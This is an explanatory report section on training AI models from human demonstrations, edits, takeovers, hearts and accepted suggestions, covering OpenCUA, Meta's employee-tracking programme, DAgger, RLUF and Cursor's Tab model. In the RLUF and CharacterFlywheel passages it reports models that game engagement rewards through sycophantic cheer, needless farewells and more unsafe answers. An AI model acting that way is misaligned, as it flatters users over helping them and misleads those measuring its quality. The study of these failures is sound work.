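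A raw recording is a video plus thousands of small events. To turn it into training examples, a program first compresses the events. It keeps only the start and end of each mouse movement, joins keystrokes into typed text, and turns Ctrl and C into one command. Then it pairs each action with a screenshot from just before. For a click, the screenshot must come from before the mouse began to move, because in a later one the pointer would already be on the button, and the model could learn to click wherever the pointer is. Each example then has the same form as in SFT. The prompt contains the goal, the screenshots and the earlier actions, and the answer is the next action, such as a click at given coordinates.

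Training on these pairs alone worked badly. After training on about 27,000 recordings (more than the team released), the model completed 4.4% of the tasks in OSWorld, a test in which agents operate real software. The recordings showed people's actions but not their reasoning. Wang and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, write the missing reasoning for every step, including what had changed on the screen and whether the previous action had worked. With this reasoning and other changes to the training, a model with 7 billion parameters trained on a similar number of recordings completed 18.5% of the tasks. Their largest model, with 72 billion parameters, scored 45.0% on a revised version of the test, the best result for an open model in 2025, though it had also trained on 8,000 runs by other AI systems.

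*OpenCUA* kept recordings in which people made mistakes. Earlier projects had asked for flawless demonstrations, which never show how to recover from an error. In *OpenCUA*, a model compares the screens before and after each action and flags steps that were wrong or unnecessary. The model being trained doesn't learn to imitate the flagged steps, but the reasoning for later steps can refer to them and explain how they were corrected. In a comparison on a smaller set of recordings, this more reflective reasoning raised the success rate from 11.5% to 15.3%.

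The results give a rough check on the compounding-error argument. On held-out recordings, the 32-billion-parameter model chose an acceptable next action 79% of the time. If any other choice had made the whole task fail, it would have completed about 19% of seven-step tasks. In OSWorld, where its successful runs averaged about seven steps, it completed 30% of all tasks within a limit of 15 steps. The two tests use different tasks, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that many departures from the recorded action are harmless or repairable. Some are neither, and Wang and colleagues describe runs that failed because the agent did not click "Save". Even with all randomness in the model switched off, a difference as small as the date on the screen could lead it to take different actions.

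Annotators made about ten recordings an hour. Labour for the whole set cost about $20,000, or less than a dollar per recording, plus $0.60 per task for the written reasoning. All the annotators signed a consent form, and nothing left their computers until they had reviewed it and chosen to upload it. Staff and a language model then checked the recordings for private information. Wang and colleagues accept that relying on consent biases the data, since it leaves out people who understood the risks and declined. They also note that annotators don't always know the most efficient way to do a task, such as a keyboard shortcut.

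### Meta's recordings of its own staff

A large technology company can collect demonstrations from the thousands of skilled computer users it already employs. In April 2026, Meta told its employees about the Model Capability Initiative (MCI), software that records mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and occasional screenshots on work computers in the United States. Roytburg (2026) reported in *Meta will start tracking employees’ screens and keystrokes to train AI tools* that the company said its models struggled with dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts, and that staff could help just by doing their daily work. The tool ran only on selected applications and websites, though The Next Web's *Meta is installing tracking software on employees’ computers to capture mouse movements* noted that Meta had not disclosed which ones. At a staff meeting, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg argued that models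 improve by being exposed to skilled people at work (Quartz, 2026).

In this report's terms, the *OpenCUA* recordings are explicit feedback and Meta's are implicit, because Meta's staff were doing their jobs, not trying to teach a model. Recordings of ordinary work don't include a written goal for each task, and the 4.4% result suggests that an agent trained on actions without reasons performs poorly. They are better suited to teaching the narrow skills that Meta named, since the right way to use a dropdown menu depends little on why someone opened it.

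Employees objected mainly to the lack of choice. When asked about opting out, chief technology officer Andrew Bosworth replied, "No there is no opt out on your work provided laptop", according to Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*. Gmail was on the approved list, and Bosworth advised anyone with concerns not to check personal email at work. Staff in Europe were exempt because of privacy and labour law. Bosworth said the project had completed a privacy review, but the *Petition Against Meta's Model Capability Initiative* states that employees who asked about reviews received no completed ones. Meta promised not to use the data in performance reviews, but in the same week it confirmed it would lay off about 8,000 people, and some employees feared they were training their replacements. In May, flyers in several offices called the programme an "Employee Data Extraction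 Factory", according to The Next Web's *Meta employees protest new mouse-tracking software days before mass layoffs* (2026). In a post quoted by Futurism, one engineer objected to a world in which people, employees or not, "are exploited for their training data".

In early June, after more than 1,500 people had signed the petition, Meta let staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time. The Next Web's *Meta will let employees stop being tracked* described this as a pause button in place of an off switch. Employees could use it to keep a password or a bank statement out of the data, but it didn't let them opt out of supplying training data altogether. It also gave no say to people outside Meta whose emails appeared on employees' screens.

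Later that month, the company discovered that its staff could access MCI data far more widely than intended. The exposure covered 45,000 internal data tables, including private conversations and performance data, according to a security notice described in WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program*. Meta said it had no indication that employees had improperly accessed any of the data, and paused the programme while it investigated, as *Meta Pauses Employee-Tracking Program Following Internal Data Leak* reported. The programme was still suspended in mid-September, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). By then the petition had more than 1,800 signatures, and Meta had indicated that participation would be optional if recording resumed. It had not said whether it had trained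 any model on the data. SQ Magazine reports that Stephane Kasriel, the executive who dealt with staff over the programme, said Meta already had enough data to judge its long-term value.

Meta could have paid volunteers for similar recordings. At *OpenCUA*'s prices, a million recordings would cost about $900,000 in labour, a tiny fraction of the $135 billion that Meta was prepared to spend on AI infrastructure in 2026. But volunteers wouldn't supply the confidential, specialised work of Meta's own engineers, which is probably what the company most wanted and what employees had most reason to protect.

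### Getting past the demonstrator

A model that perfectly imitated one person would be only as good as that person, but a model that imitates many people can be better than any of them. Suppose that each of a hundred people answers a question correctly 60% of the time and otherwise picks one of four wrong answers at random. A model that matches them gives the correct answer a probability of 60% and each wrong answer 10%. If it always outputs the most probable answer, it is right every time. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu et al., 2024) reports this effect in chess, where models trained on the games of weak players sometimes played better than any of those players. The effect depends on people making different mistakes and disappears when most of them make the same one.

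Inverse reinforcement learning offers another way to outperform the demonstrator, since a policy can earn more of the inferred reward than the person did. Shaikh and colleagues prove that DITTO would do this if, roughly, the best possible policy beats the demonstrations by more than it beats the trained model. But nobody can check this condition without knowing the true reward. It also fits poorly with DITTO's starting assumption that the person's answers are the best available, because if that were exactly true, no policy could do better. The experiments don't show whether DITTO outperforms the demonstrator, since participants compared the methods with one another and never with their own emails.

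Reinforcement learning on results removes the limit more decisively, because the reward doesn't depend on resembling a person. The classic case is AlphaGo, the Go program that Silver, Huang and colleagues described in 2016. Its first network imitated expert players and predicted their moves 57% of the time. A copy of that network then learned from winning and losing games against earlier versions of itself, and it beat the original in more than 80% of games. The full system later defeated Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world.

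Computer-use agents can follow the same path when a program can check whether they completed the task. *CUA-Lite* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides more than 30,000 such tasks and reports that both SFT and reinforcement learning improve open models. Demonstrations still matter because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behavior that already succeeds sometimes. An agent that completes a task 5% of the time has a 56% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. At 0.1%, the chance is under 2%, and the agent learns nothing from almost every attempt. Imitating demonstrations can supply the occasional success. One of the small *OpenCUA* models solved 18.4% of OSWorld tasks on a single attempt but 39.2% at least once in 16, so for about another fifth of the tasks it already had a solution to reinforce.

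No program can check whether an email to an advisor has the right tone. The reward for such tasks still has to come from people, so trying to train a model to outperform its demonstrators brings back the risk of reward hacking.

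## Learning from corrections

A correction is a change a person makes to a model's own output or action, such as fixing the tone of a draft email before sending it. Corrections cost a developer little because people make them for their own purposes. They also start from what the model did, so they concentrate on its mistakes, while a demonstration covers the whole task, including the parts the model could already do.

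### Three uses of an edit

Yao, Schloss and Selvaraj (2023), in *Improving Summarization with Human Edits*, give an example from medical notes, where a model drafts a line and a clinician edits it:

- Draft: "patient takes one aspirin daily"
- Edited: "patient doesn't want to take aspirin"

A developer can use this edit in three ways.

| Use | What the model trains on | Usual method |
|---|---|---|
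| Preference | The edited line is better than the draft | DPO |
| Target | The edited line alone | SFT |
| Cost | The draft, with a penalty for how much the clinician changed | Reinforcement learning |

A program measures the size of the edit by counting the fewest word insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn the draft into the edited line. Here the count is five, and dividing it by the draft's five words gives a normalized edit distance of 1.0.

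Each use discards some of the information in the correction. SFT doesn't use the draft. DPO uses both lines but assumes only that the edited one is better, which is the safer assumption if the clinician fixed only one of several problems. The cost gives the size of the change without the replacement text, and size is a poor guide to importance. In another of Yao and colleagues' examples, a clinician changed "chest pain" to "Denies chest pain", which reverses the meaning but has a cost of only 0.5.

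Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, studied when each use works best. Their data are logs of requests, drafts and edited versions. A model first trains on the logs and then serves users for a limited number of rounds, with the aim of keeping the total edit cost low. They assume that for any two answers A and B,

P(user edits A into B) / P(user edits B into A) = ideal(B) / ideal(A)

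where ideal(B) is the probability that the best policy for this user gives to B. People therefore tend to edit towards better answers, and the tendency is stronger when the difference is larger. This puts edits within the Bradley–Terry model, which justifies using DPO on them even though the model wrote only one answer in each pair. Misra and colleagues also assume that a single edit has at least some chance, γ, of producing the ideal answer.

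Their guarantee for SFT includes an error that more data does not remove. This error grows with 1 − γ and with the distance between the starting model and the ideal one. Suppose the starting model misplaces 60% of its probability relative to the ideal model. If γ is 0.8, editing leaves at most 12% misplaced (0.2 × 60%), so a model that imitates the edited answers comes close to the ideal. If γ is 0.1, up to 54% may remain misplaced.

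The guarantee for DPO doesn't depend on γ, since even a partial fix shows which answer is better. But it requires the logged pairs to cover the kinds of answers the trained model might give. Reinforcement learning on the cost needs no assumption about which way people edit. It needs the least data when the starting model already gives good answers fairly often and the cost is easy to predict.

The assumption about editing is convenient but doubtful. It makes the odds of an edit depend only on how good the two answers are, even though writing a paragraph takes much longer than deleting one. Someone who would like longer answers may never bother to lengthen one, and DPO on their edits would then teach the model to be brief.

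No single way of using edits is always best, so Misra and colleagues combine several. They either add the SFT loss to the DPO loss, or train several models separately and have a program learn from users' edits which one to use. They tested both methods on summaries and emails that Llama 3.1 8B wrote for a user simulated by a larger model, Qwen 3 32B. The simulated user had a hidden list of preferences, such as bullet points or an informal tone. In some logs it edited the text to fit the whole list ("thorough"), and in others to fit a random part of it ("partial"). After training on 20,000 edited summaries or 10,000 edited emails, they tested each model with the thorough user for 200 rounds. The table gives the average edit cost (lower is better).

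| Training | Summaries, thorough edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, thorough edits | Emails, partial edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| SFT | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| SFT and DPO losses added | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Switching between models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

As the theory predicts, SFT improved summaries a great deal when the edits were thorough and hardly at all when they were partial. The DPO results are harder to explain, since training on thorough edits made summaries worse than no training. This may be partly because the DPO models tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, although the researchers trimmed the repeated text. Training on the sum of the SFT and DPO losses produced far better summaries than either loss alone.

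Misra and colleagues favour switching because it had the smallest worst-case shortfall from the best method. But the average shortfall was nearly the same for switching (0.159) and the added losses (0.161). The pattern was similar when a different model, Llama 3.3 70B, simulated the test user. They did not train a model on the cost, because the method was hard to implement, so only theory supports that use. All the edits in these experiments came from simulated users with fixed lists of preferences, who, unlike people, don't get tired or miss mistakes.

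### Earlier methods

Yao and colleagues had worked with real edits three years earlier. Their method aligns the draft with the edited version and sorts the words into kept, added and deleted. Training raises the probability of the kept and added words with the ordinary SFT loss. For each deleted word, the loss is −log(1 − p), where p is the model's probability for that word. If the deleted word "daily" has a probability of 70%, the loss is 1.20. At 10%, it is 0.11.

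Clinicians and scribes made the edits during their normal work, using an app that drafted notes from recorded consultations. They had no instructions on how to edit. Yao and colleagues trained a small model on 70 notes from seven physicians. Its output scored 58.4 for word overlap with the edited notes, compared with 57.8 for plain SFT, a difference within the margin of error. The score rose to 60.4 when they mixed in older notes and gave them the same word-by-word treatment. In a separate test on GPT-2, the method scored 0.394 on a similar measure and DPO scored at most 0.379. Yao and colleagues attribute this gap to DPO penalising the whole rejected draft, although most of its words were fine. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, so the ranking may not hold for larger models.

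*Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) introduced CIPHER, a system that learns a written description of a user's preferences without changing the model. After each substantial edit, CIPHER prompts a language model to infer a preference that would explain the edit, then stores the answer, such as "bullet points, brief", with a numerical summary of the document. For a new document, it finds the descriptions stored with the most similar earlier documents, merges them and adds the result to the prompt.

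Over 200 rounds with a user simulated by GPT-4, the best versions of CIPHER reduced the total amount of editing by nearly a third for summaries and by 73% for emails. In a small check with seven people, its summaries beat those of the strongest rival method in 73% of comparisons. Users can read and correct CIPHER's description of their preferences, which they can't do with a model's weights. The descriptions were only partly accurate, however. For summaries, the best version's description was closest to the correct one of five preferences 57% of the time, and it included some tastes the user didn't have, such as "whimsical".

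### Taking over while the model is acting

When a model carries out a long task, a person can correct it before it finishes. This reduces compounding error, where one mistake leads to others. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed the standard method, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"):

1. An expert demonstrates the task, and the model trains on the demonstrations.
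2. The model attempts the task, and the expert supplies the right action for every situation it reaches.
3. The developer adds these examples to all the earlier ones, retrains the model and returns to step 2.

The model's own mistakes now determine which situations the training data cover. Apart from a small constant, the guarantee becomes

expected cost of the model ≤ expected cost of the expert + u × ε × T

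where T is the number of steps and ε is the error rate in situations the model itself reaches. The new quantity u is the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With an error rate of 2% over 50 steps, and an expert who can repair any mistake at a cost of three bad steps, the extra cost is at most 3. The bound for plain imitation was 50. If even the expert can't recover, for example because an agent has deleted the only copy of a file, u can be as large as T and the advantage disappears.

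Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game in which a kart can fall off a track floating in space, with a person supplying the correct steering. With ordinary demonstrations, more laps brought no improvement, because the person's laps were all alike and never showed how to get back from the edge. With DAgger, the kart no longer fell off after 15 rounds of one lap each. In Super Mario Bros., where a planning program played the expert, the model trained on its demonstrations often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching them, so the demonstrations never showed what to do when standing right next to one.

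People find it unnatural to name the right action for every situation, particularly while the policy being trained is in control. In a variant called human-gated DAgger, the person watches and takes over when something goes wrong. This is much easier, but it provides no labels for the periods when the person doesn't intervene.

Recent tests of DAgger on language-model agents use another model as the expert. In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026), a 30-billion-parameter model took over random turns from a smaller student model that was fixing software bugs. The larger model took over fewer turns as training went on, but it labelled every turn with the action it would have chosen. The 4-billion-parameter student then solved 27.3% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, and the 8-billion-parameter student solved 29.8%, which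 were 3.9 and 3.6 points above the best alternative training method. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) uses a scheme closer to a human takeover, in which the student starts the task and the expert model finishes it. Both papers support collecting data from the student's own situations. They don't show that people would supply labels of the same quality, and few people would label every turn of a long programming session.

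People take over from web agents for several reasons. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) observed users stepping in when an agent got stuck in a loop or ignored a requirement, such as a $100 limit on shoes. Some users only realised they wanted a particular brand of toothpaste when they saw the agent choosing another. Others took over to deal with a captcha or an awkward dropdown menu. A developer who treats every takeover as proof of a mistake would penalise the agent for not following a brand preference that the user had never stated.

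### A robot that learns from its operators

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, combine takeovers with reinforcement learning. They work at the robotics company Physical Intelligence, and their system is a vision-language-action model, a robot controller built on a language model that takes images and instructions and outputs movements. It controls two arms and sends commands to their joints 50 times a second. The model first learns from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations of many tasks. Training on one particular task then works like this:

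1. The model imitates demonstrations of the task.
2. The robot attempts the task many times. In some attempts, an expert watches and takes over by remote control when needed. People label each attempt a success or a failure.
3. A second model, the value function, learns to predict how many steps remain until success.
4. A program labels each action "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative", according to how much closer it brought the robot to success. The expert's corrections always get the positive label.
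5. The controller retrains on all the data with these labels attached. When the robot is working, the label is always set to positive.

Suppose the value function predicts 100 more steps to a folded shirt, and ten steps later it predicts 80. The robot has made 20 steps of progress in ten, an advantage of +10. If it instead drops the shirt and the prediction rises to 120, the advantage is −30. Failed attempts stay in the training data, and the controller learns from the label which actions to avoid.

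Practice more than doubled the robot's successful tasks per hour in making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved its failures. Training for cardboard box assembly had two rounds, each with 600 attempts by the robot alone and 360 with an expert ready to step in. Output fell after the first round but doubled after the second, and the final model folded and labelled boxes within a ten-minute limit about 90% of the time. In a separate demonstration, the robot made espresso for 13 hours straight.

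It isn't clear how much of this improvement came from the corrections, since the main experiments don't isolate their effect. Folding T-shirts and shorts became 50% faster over two rounds of 300 attempts without any corrections. Amin and colleagues find corrections useful for fixing large mistakes and for showing the robot solutions it would not have found alone. But they also say that a takeover disrupts the task, that the quality of corrections varies even among experts, and that corrections do little for subtle aspects such as speed.

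Labelling every correction as positive assumes that the expert always acts well. *BEE* (2026) relaxes this assumption by predicting how a person would correct a proposed movement and how consistent people would be in each dimension of the movement. The robot has to stay close to the human correction where people are consistent and has more freedom where they vary. When plugging in a cable, for instance, people may position the plug exactly but hold their elbow at any height. *OopsieRecover* (2026) has people describe what they intended as well as correct the robot, because the corrected movement doesn't show what the problem was. If a person corrects the way a robot closes a lid, for example, the problem could have been the angle, the force or the timing.

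*Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, describes other methods that use corrections to a robot's actions in ways similar to how text edits are used. Some treat the person's action as preferred to the robot's, and others use corrections to decide which attempts to train on.

### How far to trust an edit

People who edit a draft usually keep much that they would have written differently themselves. In Yao and colleagues' data, clinicians' edits affected only 6% of the tokens, whereas 46% of the tokens differed between drafts and notes that people had written independently. The two figures come from different sets of notes, and many of the differences are just alternative wordings. Even so, the gap suggests that clinicians often settle for an acceptable note when they may have been able to write a better one. A model trained to imitate such notes learns to write acceptable notes,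 which may not be as good as the best ones clinicians could write.

Editors also miss errors. *For the record* (2026), a review of AI note-taking in healthcare, reports that human checking reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. A developer would read the remaining errors as approved text. The review adds that omissions may be especially hard to catch, because the reader has to notice that something is missing. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (2025), one AI draft described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of six physicians removed the description, and the least experienced left it in. This is only one case, but it is consistent with trusting edits from less experienced physicians less.

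An unedited draft is therefore stronger evidence of quality from some users than from others. In *Ambient AI in primary care* (2026), a survey that included 141 British general practitioners who use such tools, 41% said they corrected nearly all of the generated documentation and 16% said they corrected a tenth of it or less. Suppose one draft in five contains an error and doctors never edit a correct draft. If a doctor catches 90% of errors, only 2.4% of the drafts they leave unedited are wrong. If a doctor catches 10%, the figure is 18.4%, close to the original 20%. Treating unedited drafts from both doctors as approved would train the model on many of its mistakes as if they were correct.

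Even a correct edit can be a bad training example. *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun et al., 2026) examined 30,000 patient encounters from an AI note-taking product. It estimates that in more than 45% of the edited notes, the clinician had added information unavailable to the model, such as details from a conversation outside the recording. For example, if a patient refuses aspirin in the corridor and the clinician adds this to the note, the edit is correct, but training on it teaches the model to write refusals that are not in the recording. Demonstrations that contain unfamiliar facts cause the same problem, but here the facts can differ for every patient.

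Because real edited notes are private, Jeong and colleagues built a public substitute from 5,821 hospital stays. Three small models drafted summaries, and GPT-5.5 edited them to match what clinicians had written. Training on the raw edits brought the models' summaries closer to the clinicians' but made them less faithful to the patient's records. One model's accuracy rating fell from 3.39 to 1.94 on a five-point scale. Jeong and colleagues then had GPT-5.5 check each edit against the records and undo unsupported ones. Training on the remaining edits kept much of the gain in similarity to the clinicians' summaries, with little loss of accuracy. Nurse practitioners compared summaries for ten patients. They judged the model trained on raw edits less faithful than the untrained model in eight cases, and the model trained on filtered edits at least as faithful as the untrained model in nine.

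Personal taste was harder to filter out. GPT-5.5 also had to classify each edit as a general improvement or one clinician's preference, such as bullet points over paragraphs. It agreed with the experts on only 13 of 25 edits, and the experts were unanimous on only 16. Removing the edits it classed as personal made two of the three models more faithful to the records, but their summaries matched the clinicians' less well. Some of the removed edits were probably useful to everyone, and a developer with many edits from the same clinician could use the truly personal ones to adapt the model to that clinician.

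## Learning from reactions, accepted suggestions and copied answers

Most people who use a chatbot never edit its answers, but they sometimes click a heart or thumb icon, accept a suggestion, or copy a paragraph. A company can log these actions from millions of people at almost no cost, and the feedback comes from the product's actual users rather than hired annotators. But each action carries little information, and most answers get no reaction, so developers also have to decide how to interpret the lack of one.

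### Hearts at Meta

Users of the chatbot Meta AI can press and hold an answer to react with a heart, and they do so for about one message in a thousand. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe how Meta trained a model on these hearts, a method they call RLUF. They class hearts as implicit feedback, although users give them on purpose.

They first compared how well hearts, thumbs up and thumbs down predicted whether a new user would still be active in the second week, adjusting for how heavily the person had used the chatbot on the first day. Users whose share of answers with a heart was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of staying. The same difference in thumbs up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs down with 7% lower odds. This is weak evidence that hearts measure good answers, since cheerful people may both give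 more hearts and come back more often.

Han and colleagues next trained a reward model, built from an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, to predict whether an answer will get a heart. Each training example contained up to ten earlier turns of the conversation, the user's latest message, the chatbot's answer and a label for whether the answer received a heart. The loss was again minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome.

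Only about 1 in 1,000 answers gets a heart, so a model that always predicted "no heart" would be right 99.9% of the time. Han and colleagues therefore raised the share of answers with hearts to 10% in a training set of 1 million. The resulting scores are useful for comparing answers but overstate how often people press the button.

Unlike the Bradley–Terry model, this loss never compares two answers to the same question, so a heart might be due to the answer, the topic or the user's mood. To measure how much accuracy is lost without pairs, Han and colleagues took a public dataset of choices between two answers, randomly discarded one answer from each pair, and labelled the other as accepted or rejected. A classifier trained on these single answers was only 3% less accurate at picking the preferred answer than a Bradley–Terry model trained on the full pairs, and more data narrowed the gap.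 But annotators had judged every answer in that dataset, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when 999 answers in 1,000 have no judgment.

On new conversations, the heart model scored an answer that had received a heart above one that had not 85% of the time. Han and colleagues also used it to score ten earlier versions of the chatbot on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts. The average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in how often live users gave hearts when Meta tested those versions. A company could therefore use the heart model to screen a new version before release. The high correlation is weaker evidence about single answers, because averaging over 10,000 prompts removes most of the noise. It also comes only from versions that Meta had not trained to earn hearts. The model was poor at telling true answers from false ones, so Han and colleagues treated it only as a guide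 to tone and style.

### What training on hearts changed

In the final stage, Han and colleagues combined the heart model with two reward models trained on annotators' choices, one for helpfulness and one for safety. They had a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model generate four answers to each prompt, then trained it on the highest-scoring one, with the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. They made three versions that differed only in the weight given to the heart model, and tested each on at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

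| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on helpfulness | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Weight on safety | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in live heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers in safety test | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose from about 1,000 per million messages to 1,097 and 1,280. The larger increase is very unlikely to be due to chance. The smaller one is less certain (p = 0.034) because the calculation treats every message as independent, even though one enthusiastic user can leave many hearts.

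Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% in the moderate version and 16% in the aggressive one. Those percentages mean little, because only differences between Bradley–Terry scores can be interpreted. The aggressive version was noticeably worse than the baseline, with a gap of 0.25. When two answers differ by that much, the helpfulness model predicts that annotators will prefer the higher-scoring one 56% of the time. The moderate version was only slightly worse than the baseline, with a gap of 0.07, which corresponds to 52%.

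The heart model also gave lower scores to valid refusals. People rarely send a heart after a refusal, even a valid one. Han and colleagues tried filtering such cases out of the training data, with little effect, and relied on the safety reward to counteract the bias. This worked only partly, since both versions trained on hearts gave more unsafe answers than the baseline.

The most visible change was a more cheerful tone with more exclamation marks, though the length of answers hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The two versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline and said goodbye more often. Han and colleagues attribute this to people often using hearts to close a conversation on a friendly note. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart. The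 reward model learned this association, and the policy then learned to produce farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!" even when the user wasn't ending the conversation. When one user typed gibberish several times in a row, the aggressive version said goodbye every time.

The literal goodbyes explain little of the 28% gain. If a message with "bye" gets twice the usual number of hearts, raising the share of such messages from 0.72% to 2.8% would add only about 2% to the total. Most of the gain probably came from the warmer tone. The live test can't show whether users were better off, because it measured hearts, which the training was designed to increase. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high, so that charm can't make up for a useless answer, but they did not test this.

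A later paper from Meta is more cautious about such signals. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 versions of a model that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They trained models to predict several reactions, including a thumbs up and whether the user would write again within ten minutes. They judged these predictors unsuitable as direct rewards for reinforcement learning, for four reasons:

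- Users often ignore a clarifying question and press thumbs up on the final answer, so the predictor favours long answers over questions.
- Many thumbs come at the end of a conversation, where compliments and good wishes are common. Nie and colleagues link this to the sycophancy that OpenAI found in ChatGPT.
- The ratio of positive to negative reactions differs between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation. A predictor can score well by recognising the use without judging the answer.
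- A user's mood earlier in the conversation affects the prediction more than it should.

Nie and colleagues kept two of the predictors, for thumbs up and for continuing, but used them only as extra scores when choosing which sampled answers the model should imitate. They were cautious partly because their main reward model, trained on annotators' preferences, had failed on version 12. It rated that version above the previous one 70.7% of the time on users' conversations, but only 43.7% on conversations from internal testing. Once version 12 was live, use per active user fell by 2.9%. The team now treats any win rate above 65% as a warning that the model has learned to exploit the reward.

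### Suggestions worth showing

A code editor gets a reaction to almost every suggestion, because a programmer who ignores one and keeps typing has in effect rejected it. Cursor is an AI code editor that its owner, SpaceX, has renamed Grok Build, according to Smith (2026), in *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting*. Cursor's Tab model predicts the programmer's next change. It runs whenever the programmer types a character or moves the cursor, and in 2025 it handled over 400 million requests a day. If it shows a suggestion, the programmer can accept it by pressing the Tab key.

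Bad suggestions interrupt people's work, and sometimes no model could know what a programmer will do next, so it is best to suggest nothing. One solution is a separate filter that decides when to show a suggestion. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) cites a 2022 analysis of the filter in GitHub Copilot. Copilot computed a score from 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and showed nothing if the score was under 15%. Cursor's developers instead trained the Tab model itself to withhold bad suggestions.

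They illustrate the method with a simple reward. An accepted suggestion earns +0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is

0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25

The expected reward is positive only when p, the chance of acceptance, is above 25%. The model should show a suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance, which earns +0.15 on average, but show nothing when the chance is 10%, since the suggestion would earn −0.15. A developer can set any other threshold t by rewarding acceptance with 1 − t and rejection with −t. The model never has to output an estimate of p.

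This simple reward scores a closing bracket as highly as ten correct lines, even though the bracket is easy to predict and saves almost no work. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and accounts for the size of the suggestion and the chance to jump to another place in the code and suggest more changes there.

To train on the reward, Cursor uses a policy gradient, which adjusts the model in the direction

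average of (reward × gradient of log π(suggestion given the code))

The gradient is the change to the model's internal numbers that would most quickly make that suggestion more likely. Training makes accepted suggestions more likely and rejected ones less likely. The model has to choose suggestions with some randomness, because otherwise there would be no data on how people react to alternatives.

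The method needs on-policy data because the average must be over suggestions from the model being updated. Suppose that in some situation the model shows a suggestion half the time, and programmers accept it 10% of the time. In 1,000 such situations it makes 500 suggestions, of which 50 are accepted, for a total reward of −75. Training makes the suggestion rarer, until the model shows it only 5% of the time. The old log still contains 500 suggestions, so training on it again would penalize the suggestion as heavily as before. The log also has no reactions to anything that only the new model would suggest. Cursor therefore releases a new version to users, collects their reactions and updates the model again. This cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours.

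Nie and colleagues measured a related effect in Meta's character chatbot. They trained one copy of a model on prompts from conversations with the latest version and another copy on prompts from conversations with older versions. In a live test, the copy trained on newer prompts got 10.6% more use per active user. The test varied the age of the prompts, not of the reactions, but it also supports training on data from the current model's conversations.

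The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the benefit was fewer interruptions. If programmers had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions before, they would now accept about 30 of 79, and rejected suggestions would fall from 70 to about 49.

This signal is cleaner than hearts, but it has gaps. Cursor can't tell whether a programmer would have welcomed a suggestion it withheld, so if the model wrongly stops making a certain kind of suggestion, Cursor also stops collecting the evidence that would correct the mistake. The signal also depends on how a rejection is defined. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source imitation of Cursor's training in which the editor records a rejection if the user makes another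 edit or does not press Tab within ten seconds. Someone who spends 12 seconds checking a long suggestion before accepting it would count as rejecting it.

Even a correctly recorded rejection doesn't show what the programmer wanted. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gets this from the code the programmer ends up with. When the system, at Tencent Cloud, makes a suggestion, it records the text before and after the cursor, then waits until the programmer moves to another file or changes the surrounding text. A language model cuts whatever code is then between the two recorded passages to the length of a useful suggestion, and the result becomes the training target. This is learning from a correction, and it works whether the programmer accepted, changed or ignored the suggestion. The acceptance rate rose from 25.7% to 35.7%, a relative gain of 39% compared with Cursor's 28%. These figures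 don't establish which signal is better, because the two products started from different models and may show suggestions at different rates.

### An agent that changes every five hours

Cursor later applied the same approach to Composer, an agent that follows written instructions by reading files, running commands and editing code. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes the system. Cursor usually trains Composer in simulated coding environments, but users are much harder to simulate than computers. Training on real sessions avoids the need to simulate users.

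Each cycle takes about five hours:

1. Users work with the current version, which produces billions of tokens of text and code.
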